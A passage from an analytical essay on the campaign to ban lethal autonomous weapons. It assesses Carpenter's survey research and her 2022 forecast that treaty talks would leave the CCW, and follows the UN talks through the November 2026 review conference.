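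Carpenter replied in the comments that she objected only to the inference about the Martens clause, not to survey experiments. She seems right to me on that point, because people's approval of a weapon they have been told will work is weak evidence of their moral view of one whose performance is unknown.

 

Politically, though, Horowitz's result matters, because governments that want the weapons will describe them in just these favourable terms.

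Carpenter also overstated how well the two surveys agreed. Before reading any description, Horowitz's respondents leaned against the weapons, as hers did, but only 48% were opposed, and opponents outnumbered supporters by 10 percentage points instead of 29. Some of the difference may come from the sample, which Horowitz had not drawn to represent the population. Carpenter cited 50% opposition after the favourable descriptions as proof of the public's reluctance, without saying which version produced it. That is higher than the initial 48%, so it cannot come from a version that reduced opposition.

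Carpenter had used a study of nuclear weapons as a parallel and written that it did not measure the effect of civilian deaths. A reader pointed out that it did. In one version, Americans were told that a nuclear strike would kill 25,000 Syrian civilians and a conventional strike only 100, but that the nuclear strike was twice as likely to destroy its target. Even then, 39% preferred the nuclear strike and 52% were willing to approve it, so telling people about civilian deaths does not always restore their moral objection.

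Later work suggests Carpenter and Horowitz may have been describing different people. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, argue that how stable a person's view is depends on moral conviction and on whether the person cares about the nature of the weapons or their results. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* adds that earlier experiments relied almost entirely on American respondents and often described attacks on terrorists, which may have raised approval.

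### Science fiction and the campaign's name

Before 2012, disarmament groups stayed away from the issue partly because they feared sounding like science fiction. When they took it up, they chose a name that invited the comparison. According to Carpenter, they could not escape it, so they decided to address it openly. Marc Garlasco, a veteran campaigner, told her that they had followed the advice of Tyrion Lannister, a character in *Game of Thrones*, to wear an insult as armour. They would mention science fiction films, then move on to real weapons. In the comments on a 2013 Duck of Minerva post, she added that campaigners had meant the name mainly to attract journalists.

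Critics accused them of scaremongering. Carpenter's 2014 essay for Good Authority rejects four such charges as myths:

- Films had prompted the campaign. Carpenter replies that ICRAC's founders were worried about real military robots and that their mission statement does not mention science fiction.
- The name had won the campaign its press coverage. She points out that journalists were already using Terminator references in 2007.
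- Campaigners built their case on film metaphors. At the May 2014 meeting, she says, none of them mentioned the Terminator or Robocop on the floor. They spoke of proportionality and human control, while a speaker who promised an "objective" view opened with a picture from *Terminator 2*.
- Film references were frightening the public. She cites her survey, in which neither having seen *The Terminator* nor answering questions about films beforehand had a significant effect.

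Carpenter's reply about press coverage is too strong, since she had written a year earlier that the campaign's name did seem to affect coverage. The claim about metaphors holds better for diplomacy than for publicity. In 2014 Wareham published "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" on the campaign's website.

Carpenter lists that piece among the references in *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), her article in *Perspectives on Politics*. She interviewed leading campaigners and observed their events to examine how fiction affects policy. The article develops "constitutive" theories, which hold that stories shape what people can imagine and take seriously. These theories seem to fit the campaign's history better than one in which films simply make people afraid, because the same films made the issue embarrassing in 2009 and gave campaigners a memorable name in 2012.

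Carpenter (2013), in *Beyond robopocalypticism*, doubted that films were the source of public concern about killer robots. She observed that fictional robots vary a great deal and asked why the murderous ones had become the standard reference. She suspected that people cited those stories because they were already uneasy about machines that kill.

In 2018 she and Kevin Young, a colleague at Massachusetts, published a fuller analysis in *International Studies Quarterly*, which they summarised for Good Authority. They asked 1,000 Americans which science fiction films and series they had seen. Half the sample answered these questions before the ones about autonomous weapons, and the other half answered them afterwards. The design matches Carpenter's 2013 survey so closely that the data are probably the same, which would make this a more careful analysis of the earlier result rather than an independent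 test.

The "killer robots" label again had no significant effect, and neither did the order of the questions across the whole sample. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they had answered the film questions first. This effect appeared only among the most devoted viewers.

That qualifies Carpenter's 2014 claim that film viewing made no difference. Having seen *The Terminator* may not matter, but heavy viewing apparently does, at least for a small group. The link between viewing and opposition could have other causes, because people choose their own films. The effect of question order is better evidence because Young and Carpenter controlled the order, but it comes from a small part of the sample. Their experiment also could not include Americans who had grown up without killer robots in popular culture. One unsure respondent in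 2013 first cited "too much room for error", then mentioned "the terminator in real life".

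## Carpenter's treaty forecast and the talks up to November 2026

In December 2016 the CCW's members set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons. Over the next five years the group produced 11 non-binding principles but no treaty text. At the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, Switzerland said on behalf of itself and 15 other states that the end of the group's work had "disappointed us deeply" (Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, 2021). The conference told the experts to continue their work.

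### The January 2022 column

Carpenter thought the result would help the campaign. In a January 2022 column for World Politics Review, *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’*, she wrote that the only real surprise was that campaigners were still at the CCW.

Her argument starts from the CCW's consensus rule, which lets governments that want to keep a weapon hold out for weak terms. Its protocol on incendiary weapons, for example, restricts the firebombing of civilian areas but does not forbid burning soldiers alive. Small and middle-sized states, working with NGOs, produced the stronger bans on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. For landmines and cluster munitions, they tried the CCW first and then went outside it.

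In 1996 CCW members tightened the rules on landmines but did not ban them. Canada then invited governments to negotiate a ban. Only states that explicitly supported a ban had full voting rights, and a two-thirds majority could settle a disputed point. Governments signed the treaty in December 1997, 14 months after the process began. Norway did much the same for cluster munitions after the 2006 review conference, where only 25 states had backed a declaration on them, and that treaty followed in 2008.

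NGOs need governments to call a conference of this kind, and Carpenter thinks the CCW is the best place to find them. The diplomats who deal with inhumane weapons all go there, so campaigners can learn which of them are sympathetic, hear the opposing arguments and make friends in corridors and at parties. When a few governments block a proposal, the others have a reason to go elsewhere and someone to blame. Carpenter wrote that the campaign had succeeded if its goal was to give the CCW "a chance to fail".

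This makes almost any result in Geneva look like progress, since a protocol would be a victory and a failure would win allies. Only what governments do after a failure can test the argument. Carpenter predicted that they would not wait another five years to meet about a treaty, and that the next time they did, "it won't be in Geneva". They still needed one state with the will and the money to host the talks, and she mentioned New Zealand, Austria and Germany as possibilities.

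### Why this campaign had taken longer

The landmine and cluster munition campaigners left the CCW after one failed review conference, while the killer robots campaign had stayed through two. Carpenter gave three reasons for the difference.

One was the COVID-19 pandemic, which kept diplomats and campaigners from meeting informally. But it explains little about the first three years after the 2016 conference, when people could still travel.

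Another was that the harm remained speculative and no great power wanted a ban. Carpenter credits Russia, and before it the Soviet Union, with much of the impetus for earlier pre-emptive bans. This is doubtful for blinding lasers, where Sweden, Switzerland and the ICRC did much of the early work. In *The United States should drop its opposition to a killer robot treaty* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019), Bergstrom credits the United States with the final compromise. The Pentagon adopted its own limited ban during the 1995 negotiations, and American diplomats used it as the basis for a deal. Both accounts involve help from a great power, which the killer robots campaign lacked.

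The last reason was that campaigners disagreed about what was wrong with the weapons. Some objected to the danger to civilians and others to any killing by machines, and they also differed over whether to ban all autonomous weapons or only those aimed at people. Carpenter took this point from Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, two German political scientists who thought the campaign had copied its predecessors too closely. Sauer belongs to ICRAC, so some of this criticism came from inside the movement. They had three main complaints:

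- The campaign relied on the argument that the weapons could not tell civilians from soldiers. That argument had worked against landmines, but better technology might defeat it here. Rosert and Sauer preferred to argue from human dignity, much as Gubrud had urged in 2012.
- It asked for a ban on a category of weapon, although autonomy is a function that a weapon may use only some of the time. They wanted a treaty to require human control.
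- It was considering leaving the CCW too early. In 2020 only about 30 states supported a ban, and none had come forward to lead. Rosert and Sauer suggested moving the CCW to majority voting, which they thought its rules allowed.

The campaign had begun to ask for a duty to keep human control by the time they wrote. Carpenter uses their point about framing but does not mention that they disagreed with her about leaving the CCW.

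### Would a treaty without the military powers matter?

Bergstrom also opposed leaving, for a different reason. Armies around the world had used landmines and cluster munitions for decades, so a ban could save many lives even if the United States, Russia and China stayed out. Autonomous weapons would probably belong only to the most advanced militaries for some time, so a treaty without those militaries would cover few of them. Bergstrom also doubted that Russia would feel bound by the stigma of a treaty it had no part in writing.

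Bergstrom therefore wanted the United States to repeat what it had done with lasers. The Pentagon had required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" since 2012, and a stricter version of that policy could be the starting point for a CCW protocol.

Carpenter does not mention Bergstrom in her column, but she answers the objection by arguing that the landmine and cluster munition treaties have "dramatically altered even the behavior of nonsignatories". Bergstrom agrees that those treaties created a powerful stigma, so they disagree about whether the same thing would happen with autonomous weapons.

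Carpenter's other example is weaker. She suggests that the nuclear ban treaty may have helped bring about a joint declaration by the five permanent members of the UN Security Council in January 2022 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", but Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had used the same words in 1985, long before the treaty existed.

The older treaties have also suffered setbacks since then. Russia has used landmines and cluster munitions heavily in Ukraine, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty. The stigma seems weaker among governments that fear an invasion, even those that signed.

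### Geneva again, then New York

Carpenter's first prediction came true almost immediately, but it was a safe one because the review conference had already arranged more expert talks. Her second was wrong if taken literally. The experts met again in Geneva in March 2022.

In May 2023, according to the ICRC (2023), the experts set out a structure of non-binding prohibitions and limits. That November, CCW members gave them a new mandate to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging its nature, according to a United Nations transcript. ICRC's *Future generations must be protected from the serious risks* (2024), a statement to the experts' March 2024 session in Geneva, called for a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and binding restrictions on the rest.

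Carpenter presumably meant a conference to make a treaty, so the fairer test of her forecast is whether governments began one elsewhere. Costa Rica hosted Latin American and Caribbean states in February 2023, and Austria hosted more than 140 states in Vienna in April 2024, but neither meeting started negotiations.

Austria also took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can act without Russia or the United States. It introduced the first resolution in 2023 with a group of 43 states. *Large majority against killer robots* (2023) reports that 164 states supported it in committee. Resolution 79/62 passed in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. It led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025, which were open to states that had never joined the CCW. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the Geneva experts, welcomed the newcomers in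 a briefing (*IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*).

The Assembly offered a way round the veto that Carpenter did not consider in her column, since she was looking for a process outside the UN. Governments had already negotiated the nuclear ban treaty this way, in New York after an Assembly vote. But the majority did not vote for similar negotiations on autonomous weapons. The 2025 resolution, which 156 states supported in committee, only encouraged governments to "conduct further exchanges". Stop Killer Robots, as the campaign now calls itself, found this "extremely disappointing" and described the text as an attempt to support the Geneva talks. The committee vote was similar a year later, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

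Support for binding rules grew much more. Bergstrom counted about two dozen countries behind a ban in 2019. By the middle of the November 2026 review conference, the campaign was reporting that 98 states supported a binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The two counts measure different things, because a binding instrument could ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others, which is easier for a cautious government to accept. Even so, the increase fits Carpenter's view of the CCW as a place to recruit allies. It also removes one of Rosert and Sauer's reasons for staying there, because they had suggested that a new rule needs support from about a third of the world's states before it spreads, and 98 is about half.

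### The Seventh Review Conference

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC had called for a finished treaty by the end of 2026. Delegates recalled this deadline in *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*, a note from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). In March 2026 the experts were still working towards a non-binding text that might lead to negotiations, according to Le Poidevin (2026), in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*.

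They adopted the text by consensus on 4 September. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes it as a definition of the weapons and a first step towards possible treaty talks. World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised* adds that it affirms the need for meaningful human control, the phrase campaigners had brought to Geneva in 2014. Campaigners complained that the text did not deal with weapons designed to strike people directly.

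The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Seven countries had proposed that it launch negotiations: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report. All but Panama were among the 16 disappointed states of 2021. Germany, one of Carpenter's three possible leaders, was also among the 16 but did not join the proposal.

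Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, says in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) that the whole week's work was informal as a result and that the conference never adopted its rules of procedure. If one government can hold up an agenda for a week, Rosert and Sauer's idea of introducing majority voting looks unpromising.

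Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the changes to the proposed mandate:

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
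| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" disappears |

Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty outside the CCW, and so has a reason to present the talks as hopeless. But Rauf also reported that "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and that Russia had insisted on dropping "prohibitions and restrictions". The Associated Press confirms that governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules.

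The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), a Reuters report, lists the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules, which some 100 states support. According to the Associated Press, Russia and the United States take this position because they want more freedom to develop the weapons. Russia's chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept any negotiations. Løvold blames both the United States and Russia for weakening the text during the week, but blames Russia alone for the last deletions.

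The change of verb may matter less than campaigners feared. Russia itself sponsored the mandate for a UN committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and that committee produced a treaty in 2024. But its mandate specified a convention, while the CCW's members have agreed only on an "instrument", which could turn out to be a political declaration. Any one of them can still veto it.

Officials were more positive than campaigners. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement". The Swiss foreign ministry called it a "significant step forward" (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*), though a Swiss ambassador had chaired the conference. Human Rights Watch called it "disappointing" (The Brussels Times, 2026, *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'*).

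If Carpenter's reasoning is right, governments should now leave the talks. Løvold thinks governments that are serious about the issue will have to. Rauf expects governments to wait for the results of the 2027 and 2028 talks before they consider a separate process like Norway's. Brazil wanted negotiations, and its ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said on the last day that "we cannot leave the table with empty hands."

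Meyer's remark suggests that Carpenter underestimated how many governments that want a treaty would still prefer a weak agreement with Russia and the United States to a complete breakdown. Each extension of the talks gives these governments a reason to put off leaving. Yet the CCW also produced a weak agreement on landmines in 1996, and Canada still moved negotiations elsewhere. Norway started separate talks on cluster munitions with far fewer supporters than the killer robots campaign has now. The most likely reason for the delay therefore seems to be the lack of a government to host separate talks. Austria has come closest to taking on that role, but in November 2026 it was still asking for negotiations inside the CCW.

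### Weapons already in use

The harm was speculative when the campaign began but is less so now. The Signal's *Terminators* (2025) describes an operation in Libya in March 2020 as the first known use of autonomous weapons against people. Libyan forces sent out the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone filled with explosives, and a UN report found that its users had programmed it to attack without a data link to an operator. This finding describes how the drone could work but does not establish that one chose and killed a person on its own.

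By November 2026 Reuters was reporting that AI-assisted weapons were in use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Deen presents drones as autonomous weapons and describes strikes in Sudan that reportedly killed at least 19 people, 10 of them children, but does not indicate that those drones selected their own targets. Activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike independently had appeared in a few conflicts but were not yet widespread.

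If they are right, a ban could still pre-empt wide use of the weapons, but little time is left. Several governments have now made the investments that Human Rights Watch hoped to prevent in 2012, and their armies are learning what the weapons can do in wars they badly want to win.

But the spread of the technology supports Carpenter's case against Bergstrom. The forces in Libya were not among the world's most advanced militaries, and the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, warned in November 2026 that autonomous weapons could soon become widely accessible. A treaty without the great powers would therefore restrain more potential users than Bergstrom expected in 2019.

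Battlefield use may also give campaigners victims to cite, which they lacked in 2013, but it will be difficult to prove that an autonomous weapon caused a particular injury. Doctors in field hospitals could recognise and count landmine injuries, whereas a wound from a drone that chose its own target looks the same as one from a piloted drone. Campaigners would need the weapon's software records, which armies have little reason to release.
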